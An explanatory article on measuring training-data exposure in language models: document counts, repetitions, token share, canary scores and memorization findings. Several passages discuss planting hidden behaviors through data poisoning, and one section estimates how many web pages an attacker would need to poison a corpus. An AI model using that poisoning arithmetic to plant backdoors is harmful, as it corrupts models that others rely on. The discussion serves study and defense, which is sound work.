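# How to count training-data exposure when measuring what a language model learns

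## What exposure is, and four ways to count it

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text, given everything before it. It gets this ability from training, an automatic procedure that works through an enormous body of text and adjusts the program's internal numbers to make the pieces that actually come next more probable. What the model can do depends heavily on what was in that text. Exposure is the part of the training text that bears on one particular thing the model might learn, such as a password, someone's date of birth, or a habit of answering in German. That text counts as exposure whether or not the model learns from it.

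There are several reasonable ways to count exposure, and they can give opposite answers. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) argue in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that planting a hidden behavior in a model takes about the same number of documents however much other text the training data contains. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) reported in *Hubble* that a model memorizes a password better from a small body of text than from a large one, even when the password appears exactly once in each. The first result suggests counting documents, while the second suggests that the amount of unrelated text matters a great deal and that a proportion would be the better measure.

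### From text to gradient step

A program called a tokenizer cuts training text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. English tokens are mostly whole words, but words in other languages are split more often. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) shows a 12-word German title that becomes 27 tokens. Tokenizers differ from model to model, so the same page can have different numbers of tokens for different models.

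A document is one self-contained text, such as a web page or, in later stages of training, a single question with its answer. Training software usually joins documents end to end with a marker in between, cuts the result into sequences of fixed length, and groups the sequences into batches. In Hubble, a family of models that Wei and colleagues built to study memorization, each sequence is 2,048 tokens long and each batch holds 1,024 sequences, or about 2.1 million tokens.

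At every position in the batch, the model assigns a probability *p* to the token that comes next. The training loss at that position is the negative logarithm of this probability, −log *p*. With natural logarithms, a token with a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69, and a token with a probability of one in a hundred has a loss of 4.6. The procedure that Jurafsky and Martin describe averages the loss over the batch and then computes the gradient, which measures how the loss would change with a small change in each parameter (an adjustable number in the model). A gradient step moves all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and the process repeats with the next batch. The shorter Hubble runs, of 100 billion tokens, take 48,000 such steps, and the longer ones, of 500 billion, take 238,500.

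An epoch, or a pass over the data, is one complete run through the training corpus. Large training runs often stop well short of one. *Closing the Loop* (2026), which presents a training recipe for one type of language model, used about 210 billion tokens from a collection of 2.28 trillion in its main run, or 9% of a pass. A document in that collection had roughly a 9% chance of being used at all, so finding a text in a training corpus does not show that the model was exposed to it.

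Pretraining is the long first stage, mostly on web text. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, more specialized set, for example to make the model follow instructions. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that Olmo 3, an openly documented model family, used 5.93 trillion tokens in the main pretraining stage and 45 billion in all the training that turns the result into an assistant. A thousand documents therefore make up a share about 130 times larger of the assistant training than of the main pretraining stage.

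### The units and the formula that links them

Document count is the number of separate training documents or examples that carry the behavior in question. Call it *n*.

Repetition count, *r*, is how many times training uses the same text, whether because the corpus contains copies or because the run makes several passes. For facts, the wording matters less, so the natural unit is the fact exposure, which is one occurrence of the fact in any wording. For example, in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained models on invented biographies, reshuffling the sentences and picking new templates each time a biography appeared. The exact text therefore rarely recurs, even though every pass repeats facts such as the person's birth city.

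Token share, *s*, is the number of relevant tokens divided by the total number of training tokens. When the relevant tokens are one whole data source, such as Wikipedia or the biographies, researchers also call *s* the mixing ratio.

These units are tied together by arithmetic. If *n* documents have *l* relevant tokens each, training uses each document *r* times, and the whole run processes *D* tokens, then

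*s* = *n* · *l* · *r* / *D*

Souly and colleagues planted 250 documents in the pretraining text of models of several sizes. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so using each one once makes 250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of a 12-billion-token run, the standard length for their smallest model, and 0.00016% of the 260-billion-token run of their largest model. The share differs by a factor of almost 22 even though both runs contain the same number of planted documents.

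The formula can also be solved for document length. Gu and colleagues mention that a run of 32 billion tokens, a tenth of them from a set of 320,000 biographies, goes through the set about 100 times. That is 3.2 billion tokens over about 32 million readings, or about 100 tokens per biography, roughly the length of five short sentences. Model developers track the same quantities. A table in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) lists for every data source the raw tokens (*n* · *l*), the number of epochs (*r*), the "effective" tokens after repetition, and the resulting share.

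Gradient influence, the remaining unit, uses gradients to estimate how much one training example changed a chosen output of the model. It does not fit into this formula. The other units count all relevant tokens equally, but a sentence that the model already predicts well has a small loss and changes the parameters less than a surprising one does. We can write the total influence as a sum of weights, one for each time training uses a relevant example. If all the weights were equal to some *w*, the sum would be *n* · *r* · *w*, and computing it would give no more information than counting. Influence is worth computing only if the weights differ a lot and the estimates of them are reasonably accurate.

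### Which tokens, and a share of what?

The definitions are exact, but published numbers often leave out choices that can shift a result by a factor of twenty.

One choice is which tokens to count as relevant. The 1,680 tokens above are the average length of the whole planted document, including ordinary text before the part meant to affect the model. That figure also depends on the tokenizer. Souly and colleagues made the nonsense part of each document by drawing 400 to 900 tokens at random from one vocabulary, and put at most 1,000 characters of normal text in front. Those lengths are hard to reconcile with an average of 1,680 tokens, so the models' own tokenizer presumably split the nonsense into smaller pieces. In other settings, some tokens carry no loss. A later training stage in *Closing the Loop* applies the loss only to the response in each pair of instruction and response, so the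 instruction affects the gradient only as context. Whether to count instruction tokens in *l* is a matter of convention.

A share also depends on the unit being counted. Wei and colleagues inserted 79.9 million tokens of test material into their corpus, in short pieces spread over 818,000 sequences. That is 0.08% of the tokens in the 100-billion-token run but 1.67% of the sequences. Shares of documents are even harder to compare with shares of tokens. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), a study of attackers who post comments on web pages that later become training data, compares its estimate of 0.13% of documents with Wikipedia, which makes up 0.067% of the documents in a large open corpus. The comments have the larger share of documents but might well not have the larger share of tokens, since a comment is usually much shorter than an encyclopedia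 article.

The proportion of planted text also depends on whether the denominator is the clean tokens or all tokens. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) sets the amount of planted text as a fraction *f* of the clean tokens, then converts it to a share of all tokens, *f*/(1 + *f*). The conversion barely changes 5%, which becomes 4.8%, but it reduces 100% to 50%.

### Telling count from share

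Suppose a model trained on some number of relevant documents shows the behavior and a model trained on fewer does not. This comparison can't show whether the behavior requires a certain number of documents or a certain share of the training data. If *l*, *r* and *D* stay fixed, the formula makes the share equal to the document count multiplied by a constant. A single run gives one value of each, and in a series of runs of equal length the two rise in proportion.

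*Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) is a clear example of such a series. It trained small models on 1.1 billion tokens each, with examples of a comparison task making up 0, 0.01, 0.1 or 1% of the total. At 0.01% the models never learned the correct procedure, and at 1% they learned it within the first thousand steps. The experiment was designed to answer other questions, and it can't show whether 1% worked because the share was large enough or because 11 million tokens were enough.

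Watching a single run over time also does little to separate the effect of the number of relevant documents from the effect of their share of the text. If the documents are spread evenly, the number used so far grows while their share of the text so far stays level. But the number of gradient steps and the model's general competence also grow, and any of the three could explain a change in the results.

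There are decent mechanical reasons to expect learning to depend on either the number of insertions or their share of the training data. The number could matter because Hubble uses the same batch size in its short and long runs, so an inserted passage has the same weight in its batch's average loss in both. But an average batch contains 17 insertions in the short run and only 3.4 in the long one. The share could therefore matter because the long run has many more updates on unrelated text between insertions, and those updates may undo part of the effect.

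The way to find out is to vary the units independently across runs, plot the learning curves against each unit in turn, and see under which unit the curves coincide. Three runs are enough to show the idea, using the numbers from above:

| Run | Relevant documents | Tokens in the run | Token share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 250 | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| B | 250 | 260 billion | 0.00016% |
| C | about 5,400 | 260 billion | 0.0035% |

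If learning depends on the document count, A and B should show similar effects and C a stronger one. If it depends on the share, A should match C, and B should show a weaker effect. Physicists use the same kind of test and call such a match a collapse, because several curves fall onto one. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) found that the loss curves of networks of different sizes collapse after rescaling. It also found that subtracting the wrong constant from the loss destroyed the collapse, which matters because a match that any rescaling could produce would not be evidence.

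One weakness of the test is that something else may change along with *D*. Developers usually train larger models on more text, and Souly and colleagues did too, using about 20 tokens per parameter. Larger models also tend to learn from fewer examples. The extra text may therefore weaken the effect while the extra parameters strengthen it, and the curves may coincide because the two cancel. Ruling that out requires training the same model on different amounts of text. Souly and colleagues included some such runs for their two smallest sizes, and Wei and colleagues trained each of their two sizes on both 100 and 500 billion tokens.

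Experiments can separate repetition from the document count in the same way. *Tolerance Principle and Small Language Model Learning* (2026) taught a small model an artificial grammatical rule and independently varied the number of examples, the proportion of exceptions and the number of passes. When the rule had no exceptions, the model began to beat chance at 400 examples with four passes (1,600 total showings) and at 200 examples with ten passes (2,000). Repeated examples substituted for fresh ones at a rate close to one for one, though a single simple rule in a very small model is weak evidence for a general law.

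The curves may not coincide under any of the units. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on 5,000 examples meant to make it answer in German whenever a certain name came up, but it never did. When they mixed the same 5,000 examples with 100,000 harmless ones of the same kind, it answered in German 72% of the time. The effect grew even though the count of the original examples stayed the same and their share of the data fell from 100% to just under 5%.

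### Learned, shown and retained

A dose has to predict something, and researchers measure at least three different things under the name of learning.

The most sensitive measure of learning is a rise in probability. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) inserted passages about invented people and events into a model's training and tracked the log probability the model gave to a key phrase. They measured immediate learning as the rise in this value from just before the insertion to its highest point in the next 50 steps. This measure can detect a gain from a single exposure, long before the model would produce the phrase unprompted.

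Whether the behavior appears in the model's outputs is a stricter criterion. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it can be low even when each token is likely. If each of 50 tokens has a probability of 0.9, the chance of sampling the passage word for word is about half a percent. At 0.99 each, it is 60%. A modest increase in each token's probability can therefore look like a sudden onset of recitation. In Wei and colleagues' larger model, trained on the smaller corpus, the loss on Wikipedia passages differed measurably from that on unseen passages once the training text contained 4 copies of a passage. Verbatim recall showed a difference only at 16 copies. The number of repetitions it takes to memorize a passage thus depends on the measure.

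Then there is retention, how much of a learned effect is left after further training on other data. Chang and colleagues define it as a fraction. Write *ℓ* for the log probability of the key phrase. Then

retention = (*ℓ* later − *ℓ* before the first exposure) / (*ℓ* at the peak after the last exposure − *ℓ* before the first exposure)

If the value starts at −10, peaks at −6 and later sinks to −9, the model has kept a quarter of the gain. A fraction of zero means the model has lost the whole gain.

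A unit of exposure that predicts learning may not predict retention. Souly and colleagues trained on three different mixtures of relevant and clean data until a planted behavior worked almost every time. When they continued training on clean data alone, the behavior faded at different speeds. The distinction between learning and retention also matters for the disagreement about passwords and planted documents. Testing at the end of a long run partly measures retention, because more unrelated training has happened since the average exposure, so some of the apparent effect of token share could be forgetting.

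### Who needs to know

The choice of unit affects how seriously safety researchers should take an attack. In a training run of 15 trillion tokens, the size that Jurafsky and Martin give for the largest Llama 3.1 model, an attacker who needs a 0.0035% share of the data to plant a behavior must place 525 million tokens, or about 310,000 documents of the length above. If the attack needs a fixed count instead, 250 documents are enough. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* estimates that 0.13% of attempted comments would make it into a training corpus. At that rate, the attacker would have to post on some 240 million pages in the first case and about 190,000 in the second, and only the second is feasible with automated commenting. If the surrounding data matters as much as Clarke and colleagues found, defenders who test a suspicious set of examples by itself can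 also pass a set that becomes harmful when mixed with other data.

A privacy auditor might find someone's phone number on sixteen pages of a corpus and have to judge whether the model will output it. If the risk depends on the phone number's share of the corpus, a larger corpus offers some protection, and Wei and colleagues recommend diluting sensitive data this way. But if the risk depends on how many copies there are, adding text changes nothing and somebody has to remove the copies. The auditor also has to consider retention, because a phone number the model learned early and has since lost is a much smaller risk than one it can still produce.

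Data curators have a limited number of training tokens, which they can use to add new documents or repeat the ones they have. They can't tell from the formula alone which will teach the model more. A model may learn almost nothing from documents that make up a small share of its training data. Gu and colleagues trained a small model on a mix that was 20% biographies, and its accuracy was still close to zero after each biography had appeared about 3,000 times. One remedy they propose is to discard some of the biographies at random. If biographies keep the same share of the mix, each remaining one appears more often, and the model ends up learning about more people than before.

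## Repetitions of the same text

Text repeats in a training corpus because websites copy one another, publishers reprint old novels, and developers make several passes over data they consider good. Anyone who has the corpus can easily estimate the repetition count, *r*, by searching for a sentence and counting the hits, but this can miss much of the repetition that matters. Even at the same count, models can range from remembering a text perfectly to not remembering it at all.

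### Canaries and the canary score

The cleanest way to study repetition is to plant a text that occurs nowhere else and control how often training uses it. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, named such a text a canary, after the birds that warned miners of gas. Their test has four steps:

1. Choose a sentence with a gap in it, such as "The random number is" followed by nine digits. The gap has a billion possible fillings. Call the set of them *R* and its size |*R*|.
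2. Draw one filling at random and insert the completed sentence into the training data a chosen number of times.
3. Train the model exactly as one would have done otherwise.
4. Compute the probability that the trained model gives to each possible sentence and sort them from most to least probable. The position of the planted sentence in this list is its rank.

The result is then

canary score = log₂|*R*| − log₂(rank)

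With a billion candidates, rank 1 scores log₂(10⁹) = 29.9 bits and rank 1,000 scores 29.9 − 10.0 = 19.9 bits. Each additional bit halves the number of candidates that someone with access to the model would have to try before reaching the right one. Carlini and colleagues call this number "exposure". The name can be confusing because the number measures the result of training, while the dose is the number of insertions in step 2.

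The comparison with other candidates is needed because models give some strings a high probability without having seen them. In one run on a small corpus of financial news, the planted sentence had 14.63 bits of surprise (the negative base-2 logarithm of its probability). The next most probable candidate, which differed by one digit, had 18.56. The model therefore gave the planted number about 15 times the probability of the next candidate, although the planted number was special only in having appeared in the training data.

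A high score doesn't mean the model will produce the canary. In that run, the most probable digit after the opening words was 0, while the planted number began with 2, so a user who typed the opening and accepted the top suggestion would not have seen the planted number. The maximum score depends on the number of candidates. A four-digit code can't score more than 13.3, which would be a middling score for a nine-digit number.

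A model that has memorized no canaries still gets an average exposure score above zero. In *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure*, Jagielski (2023) calculates that a random ordering gives a median score of 1 and a mean of about 1.44, and that a quarter of canaries score 2 or more by chance.

The same note shows how to turn a canary score into a statement about a single copy. Differential privacy is a formal guarantee that limits how much one record can affect a model. Under a guarantee with parameter ε, an attacker who guesses which records were in the training data can't have a rate of correct hits higher than *e*^ε times the rate of false alarms. A median canary score of *m* implies that ε is at least ln 2 × (*m* − 1). Auditors often plant several copies of each canary to get a measurable score, and must then divide this lower bound by the number of copies. A median score of 9 from eight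 copies gives a lower bound of 5.5 for the eight together but only 0.7 for one.

### How memory grows with the number of copies

In the early canary experiments, repeating a text had very different effects on different models. A translation model that Carlini and colleagues trained on 100,000 sentence pairs memorized a canary completely after four insertions. In Smart Compose, Google's system for completing sentences in emails, which trains on more than a billion sequences, 10,000 insertions raised the score only to 10, far too low for anyone to extract the text. The insertion counts differ by a factor of 2,500, but the canary's shares of the training sequences are fairly close, at about 0.004% and 0.001%. This suggests that the rest of the training data may matter, though the two systems also differed in their task and in the number of passes over the data.

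In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) used the natural duplicates in a real corpus to draw what became the standard curve of memorization against duplication. They tested GPT-Neo, a family of models with up to 6 billion parameters, on the Pile, the 825-gigabyte public corpus it was trained on. They grouped sequences by how often each appears in the Pile, from 2 to about 900 times, and sampled 1,000 from each narrow range of counts. They then gave the model the beginning of each sequence and had it continue, always taking the most probable next token. A sequence counted as extractable if the next 50 tokens matched the original exactly.

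The extractable fraction rose with the logarithm of the number of copies, so going from 10 copies to 20 adds about as many percentage points as going from 100 to 200. Each additional copy therefore adds less than the one before. The fraction also rose with model size and prompt length. A tenfold increase in parameters added 19 percentage points, and the largest model reproduced 33% of the test sequences with a 50-token prompt and 65% with a 450-token prompt.

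Some of these completions were ordinary prediction. GPT-2, an older model family trained on a different corpus, completed about 6% of the same sequences, mostly number series and stock phrases, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%. The more serious weakness is that the number of repetitions wasn't randomized. A passage that occurs 800 times on the web is probably a different sort of text from one that occurs twice, and that difference could make it easier to learn.

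Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, used canaries, which let the experimenter choose how often a text is repeated. They fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to rewrite emails, and replaced some ordinary examples with canaries in which the rewritten email ended with a made-up four-digit code. This kept the length of training the same. After eight appearances, the median score was about 4. After 16, scores reached their maximum of 13.3, and the model could often reproduce the code.

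The threshold fell when the run also contained canaries that were repeated more often. Canaries that appeared only twice scored well above chance in runs that also contained canaries with up to 64 appearances. When every canary in the run appeared exactly twice, the scores fell to chance. These two designs also differ in the total number of canary examples, but a cleaner comparison with a model that reads screenshots gave the same result. The researchers kept a group of rare canaries fixed, including their positions in training, and added others that appeared 8 or 16 times. The median score rose from 4.1 to 7.0 for canaries shown once, and from 10.0 to the maximum of 14.3 for canaries shown twice.

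A likely explanation is that the model learns the general task of tying a record to an arbitrary code from the frequent canaries, so it has less left to learn from a rare one. For Hubble, Wei and colleagues trained three small models, each with only one kind of inserted text in its training data (copyrighted passages, private data or test questions), and each behaved like the model trained with all three. This seems to contradict the explanation but would fit it, since learning one kind of text would help the model little with another. If the explanation is right, auditors who save money by planting canaries at many doses in one run will overestimate how well a model remembers a rare secret that appears without similar, more frequent records.

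The effect of repeated copies also depends on when they appear in training. For Qwen3-1.7B, moving the same eight appearances from the first fifth of training to the last raised the median score from 3.3 to 6.8. For GPT-OSS-20B, a larger model, the same move raised the score from 3.7 to the maximum when the learning rate, which sets the size of each gradient step, stayed constant. Under a commonly used schedule that shrinks the steps towards the end of training, the move lowered the score from 8.8 to 1.3. The model has less time to forget late copies, but it learns little from them if the steps are tiny.

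Whether the code was visible in the input made the most difference. When it was visible and the model only had to repeat it in the answer, GPT-OSS-20B had a median score below 1.2 after 64 appearances, which is about chance. When the code was blacked out in the input, 16 appearances were enough to reach the maximum score. A model that can copy the code from its input already predicts it almost perfectly, so these examples barely change the parameters. Someone who counts how often a phone number occurs in training data should therefore also check how often the text just before it already contains the number.

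### Counting copies in a real corpus

Outside such experiments, researchers have to search the training data to count repetitions. Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, used an index that returns the exact number of times a sequence of tokens occurs in a corpus. The study covered two model families with public training data, Pythia (trained on the Pile) and OLMo 2 (trained on the newer OLMo-mix).

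The search has to use short pieces of text. The corpora contain many copies of well-known novels, yet a search for a 140-word paragraph typically finds nothing, because the copies differ somewhere in a line break or a quotation mark. Nik Khah extended 12 passages word by word and tracked the number of matches. For most passages, the number held steady up to 40 words, but for a minority it fell by a factor of ten or more after 25 words, and for one it was zero by the tenth word. The study used sentences of 10 to 16 words, which are long enough to come from only one book and short enough to stay the same across copies.

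Even then, the count is a minimum. A sentence with a curly apostrophe is a different token sequence from the same sentence with a straight one, so the index returns only the version in the query. For OLMo 2, the index also omits a short final stage of training on separate data.

With these counts, Nik Khah could ask how many copies it takes before a model's loss on a sentence reveals that the sentence was in the training data. The comparison sentences were mostly the same sentences with one word changed to a near-synonym, and a search confirmed that the corpus did not contain them. The measure was the AUC, which is here the chance that a randomly chosen training sentence has a lower loss than a randomly chosen comparison sentence, so that 0.5 means guessing. For the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model and sentences from the middle of six novels, the results were:

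| Copies in OLMo-mix | AUC of the loss test |
|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | 0.66 |
| 10 to 99 | 0.59 |
| 100 to 999 | 0.57 |
| Famous lines, median about 1,200 | 0.83 |

From 1 copy to nearly 1,000 the test does not improve at all. The slight decline is within the margin of error.

However, sentences differ in difficulty, which could hide an effect of the copies. A second design removes this problem by comparing the losses of two models on the same sentence, one trained on OLMo-mix and the other on the Pile. A sentence that is common in one corpus may be rare in the other, since the two counts are only weakly related (a rank correlation of 0.15). If copies matter, the model whose corpus contains more of them should have the lower loss. Nik Khah compared sentences only with others from the same novel, because one model family may be better at Melville. Across 747 sentences, the rank correlation between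 the difference in copies and the difference in loss was −0.08 for models of about 7 billion parameters and −0.07 for models of about 13 billion. These correlations are in the expected direction, but the difference in copies explains less than 1% of the variation in the difference in loss.

The loss test works above a thousand copies, but the second design fails in that range. Literary sentences with that many copies are famous ones, such as opening lines and much-quoted verses, and they are common in both corpora. The design therefore cannot separate the effect of the copies from the effect of anything else associated with fame.

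Two observations suggest that the copies do matter at that level. In the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, the advantage of an original sentence over its one-word edit grows with the number of copies, while in two smaller models it doesn't. All three models were given the same sentences, so fame alone can't account for the difference, though the evidence above a thousand copies rests on only twelve lines. The other observation comes from Hubble, where Wei and colleagues inserted passages from popular and obscure books equally often. The smaller model memorized both about equally well, and the larger one memorized the popular books only slightly better. But a random page of a popular novel is much less well known than a famous line.

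Hubble also shows a measurable drop in loss after only 4 copies, which is hard to reconcile with a flat line up to 1,000. Random assignment partly explains the discrepancy because it averages out differences between passages, which are large in natural text. Nik Khah's original sentences had a lower loss than their one-word edits in more than 90% of pairs, by about 0.4 per token, and the gap was about as large for sentences with one copy as for those with a hundred. The choice of a single word thus affected the loss far more than a hundredfold difference in copies. The discrepancy may also arise because the exact count is a poor measure of exposure.

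### What a near-copy is worth

Copies that differ by a few words also contribute to memorization. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) fine-tuned a model on books into which they had inserted 100-token canaries, then tested how well the model's loss separated these canaries from similar ones it was not trained on. The AUC was 0.59 with one copy and 0.90 with ten exact copies. When nine of the ten copies each had 4 tokens replaced, the AUC was still 0.87, and with 32 tokens replaced it was 0.68.

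*The mosaic memory of large language models* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2026), a later paper by the same researchers, expresses the effect of a near-copy as a fraction of the effect of an exact copy. The researchers first trained models with one, two or more exact copies and recorded how well the membership test worked for each number. They then trained models with near-copies, looked up how many exact copies would have given the same result, and divided that number by the number of near-copies. They did this for four models of roughly 1 to 3 billion parameters.

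| Change to the 100-token text | Worth of one near-copy, in exact copies |
|---|---|
| One random token inserted after every 20 | 0.83 |
| 10 tokens replaced | 0.60 to 0.65 |
| 50 tokens replaced | 0.13 to 0.19 |

The insertion figure is for GPT-Neo alone, and the replacement figures are the range the paper reports across models. Meaning made little difference. Replacements that fit the context were only slightly better than random ones, and paraphrases seemed to aid memorization mainly through the words they shared with the original. For verbatim memory, a near-copy therefore counts according to how much wording it shares with the original. Rewordings of a fact count differently, because a model can learn the fact without memorizing the sentence.

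These fractions allow a rough correction of the exact count. In SlimPajama, a public corpus whose developers had already removed duplicate documents, a sequence with 1,000 exact copies has on average another 3,000 near-copies with about a tenth of the tokens changed. At 0.6 each, these count as 1,800 exact copies, for a total of 2,800. More than 20,000 sequences differ from the original in at most half their tokens, and even at 0.13 each these would add roughly another 2,000. The true dose could then be almost five times the exact count. This estimate assumes that fractions measured on a few planted canaries still add up when there are thousands of copies, which may well not be true.

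The correction also varies from text to text. Shilov and colleagues found that almost 30% of duplicated sequences in the Pile have at least one near-copy with at most 4 changed tokens, and that 10% have as many near-copies as exact ones. The horizontal axis of the 2022 duplication curve is therefore wrong by different amounts for different sequences. Random errors like these weaken correlations, so they may also partly explain why Nik Khah's correlation of −0.08 is so weak.

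Deduplication tools also miss near-copies. Many delete only repeated stretches of at least 50 tokens, and four changes spread evenly over 100 tokens are enough to leave no shared stretch that long. A corpus can pass such a filter and still give a model nearly the full exposure to the text.

### How many copies it takes depends on the test

Even with a perfect count, the threshold would depend on the test, as it did for Hubble's Wikipedia passages. The table sets those passages beside Wei and colleagues' other results for the same model, which has 8 billion parameters and saw each inserted text between 0 and 256 times:

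| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Answering benchmark questions that were in the training data | better than on unseen questions after 1 copy |
| Loss on Wikipedia passages | measurably lower after 4 copies |
| Word-for-word recall of the same passages | measurable after 16 copies |
| Supplying a missing detail of a biography, given all the text before it | close to 100% correct after 16 copies |
| Picking the right username out of ten, given a description of the person | 34% correct after 64 copies |

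If a court asked whether the model had memorized a Wikipedia passage after training on 4 copies, the answer would be yes based on the loss and no based on the recall test. For the biographies, the answer also depends on the prompt. An attacker must already know most of the biography to get the near-perfect score, and accuracy is considerably lower for an attacker who knows only the name.

Any such threshold also needs a baseline measured on text the model has never seen. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) prompted the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model with the beginnings of Wikipedia passages and checked whether it continued them correctly for 10 tokens. It did so for 7.5% of passages from the training data, but also for 1.8% of comparable passages it had never seen. About 24% of the apparent cases of memorization were therefore ordinary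 prediction. A duplication curve built on such short continuations would start above zero for texts with no copies in the training data.

Strict recall tests err in the other direction, by missing text that the model has memorized. For Llama 3.1 70B and 50-token passages from books, Cooper and colleagues calculated how probable a passage must be before predictability alone becomes an implausible explanation. The threshold ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹ across books, which is an average probability of only 0.3 to 0.4 per token. Reaching it is good evidence of memorization if the text is otherwise unpredictable, even though nobody could ever sample a passage that improbable. Cooper and colleagues therefore want to reserve "extractable" for passages that pass this test and that the model will also almost certainly produce within a realistic number of attempts.

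The number of repetitions needed to detect exposure also varies between models. *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, by Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026), applied the same test to six models that forecast numerical series. Planted series became detectable after 8 to 80 exposures in five of the models, but were still undetectable after 320 in the sixth. A privacy rule such as "no more than ten copies" would therefore be too strict for some models and too lax for others.

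### Repeated or fresh tokens

Developers who repeat data deliberately usually care less about whether the model can recite it than about whether the model improves.

Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, tested this by holding the share of repeated data constant and varying the number of repeats. In each run, 90% of the tokens came from documents used once and 10% came from a smaller pool of repeated documents. Doubling the number of repeats halved the pool. They measured the loss on text that no run had trained on.

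Intermediate repeat counts gave the worst results. A model with 34 million parameters did worst when it saw a pool of about 50,000 tokens some 1,400 times, and one with 344 million parameters did worst when it saw a pool of 4.5 million tokens about 155 times. Repeated text made up a tenth of the training data. The loss rose by only 1 to 4%, but even small reductions in loss take a lot of computation in this range. The larger model ended with the loss that a run without repetition would have reached after two thirds of the computation.

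The model soon learns all it can from a small pool of repeated text, and can store it in few parameters. A large pool with few repeats is almost as good as fresh text. A pool of intermediate size does the most harm, because it is large enough to take up much of the model's capacity and is repeated often enough for the model to memorize it at the expense of everything else. Chudnovsky and colleagues reproduced this peak in harm in a simple linear regression with duplicated data points, so it doesn't depend on anything peculiar to language models.

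Within the tested range, the most harmful number of repeats is about 2.31 × 10¹⁰ / *N*^0.96, where *N* is the number of parameters. At 8 billion parameters, the formula gives about 7 repeats, which developers might actually use. But 8 billion is a long way to extrapolate from 344 million, and somewhere above 60 billion parameters the formula gives less than one repeat, which makes no sense.

These results are for text in general, but a developer may want the model to become good at one subject for which there is little data. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments that mixed web text with a limited supply of mathematics, code, Wikipedia or medical text, and repeated that supply one to seven times. The loss on new text from the same subject was lowest at around five repeats for mathematics and at fewer for the other three subjects.

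Each extra repeat in these runs replaced web text, so the subject's share of the run rose with the repetition count. The researchers separated the two effects by also varying the amount of unique text on the subject, from 2.5% to 10% of the run. Five repeats of mathematics make up 12.5% of the run at the low end and 50% at the high end. The best number of repeats hardly changed with the amount of unique text (the correlation was 0.02), so the point at which repetition starts to hurt depends on the repetition count rather than the share.

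The best number of repeats was higher for more predictable subjects, meaning those with a lower loss. Its correlation with the lowest loss reached was −0.94, though four subjects are too few to establish a general rule. Li and colleagues attribute the correlation to noise. They argue that repeated training first picks up general patterns in the data and then accidental details, and that a predictable subject contains fewer of those details.

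Li and colleagues found that larger models do best with slightly more repeats. This seems to conflict with *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (Wang and Kanamori, 2026), which found that the best count tends to fall as models grow. Of the counts first tested on medical papers from PubMed, 12 repeats were best for a model with 200 million parameters and 8 for one with 520 million. On a collection of mathematical and scientific text, cutting the repeats from 16 to 8 lowered the larger model's loss by about 0.5, even though it also halved the length of training.

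The results differ because Li and colleagues enlarged the pool in proportion to the model, while Wang and Kanamori kept it at 100 million tokens. Wang and Kanamori also kept the pool's share of the training data at 80%, so eight repeats gave their largest model about a billion tokens in total, or two per parameter. A large model can memorize such a small pool very quickly. Li and colleagues used more than 100 tokens per parameter. When they kept the amount of training data fixed instead, they too found that the best repetition count fell as model size increased. A developer can therefore apply the best count from a small model to a larger one only if the supply of unique text grows as well, and for scarce data it usually doesn't.

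## Exposures per fact

Counting exposures to a fact requires deciding what a single fact is. In *Physics of Language Models*, a series of experiments with small models and invented data, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) define a piece of knowledge as a name, an attribute and a value, such as Anya Forger, birthday, October 2, 1996. Text counts as an exposure only if it connects all three. A biography that gives someone's birthday, university and employer is therefore one exposure to each of three facts. One pass over the data can contain many exposures to the same fact. Allen-Zhu and Li consider it plausible that one pass over Wikipedia includes a thousand exposures to the capital of the United States.

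### Sixteen texts about one person

Suppose three otherwise identical models each train on a different set of texts about Anya Forger, and every text names her once.

| Training text | Distinct documents | Uses of each document | Mentions of her name | Exposures to her birthday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One biography, repeated | 1 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Rewordings of the biography | 16 | 1 | 16 | 16 |
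| Documents that name her but omit her birthday | 16 | 1 | 16 | 0 |

Counting her name gives 16 in every case, including the one where the model has no chance to learn the birthday. Counting documents about her also fails, because it gives the same number whether the documents reword the fact or omit it. Among real documents, an encyclopedia article may give a birthday twice, in a summary box and in the opening sentence, while a long magazine profile may never give it.

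At least when the test is a question, a model doesn't learn the birthday equally well from the repeated biography and the 16 rewordings, so the number of exposures isn't all that matters.

### What varied wording adds

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in an earlier part of *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people with six facts each: birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and city of work. They trained a model with 124 million parameters for 540 passes over one six-sentence biography per person. Then they fine-tuned it to answer questions such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?" for half of the people and tested it on the other half.

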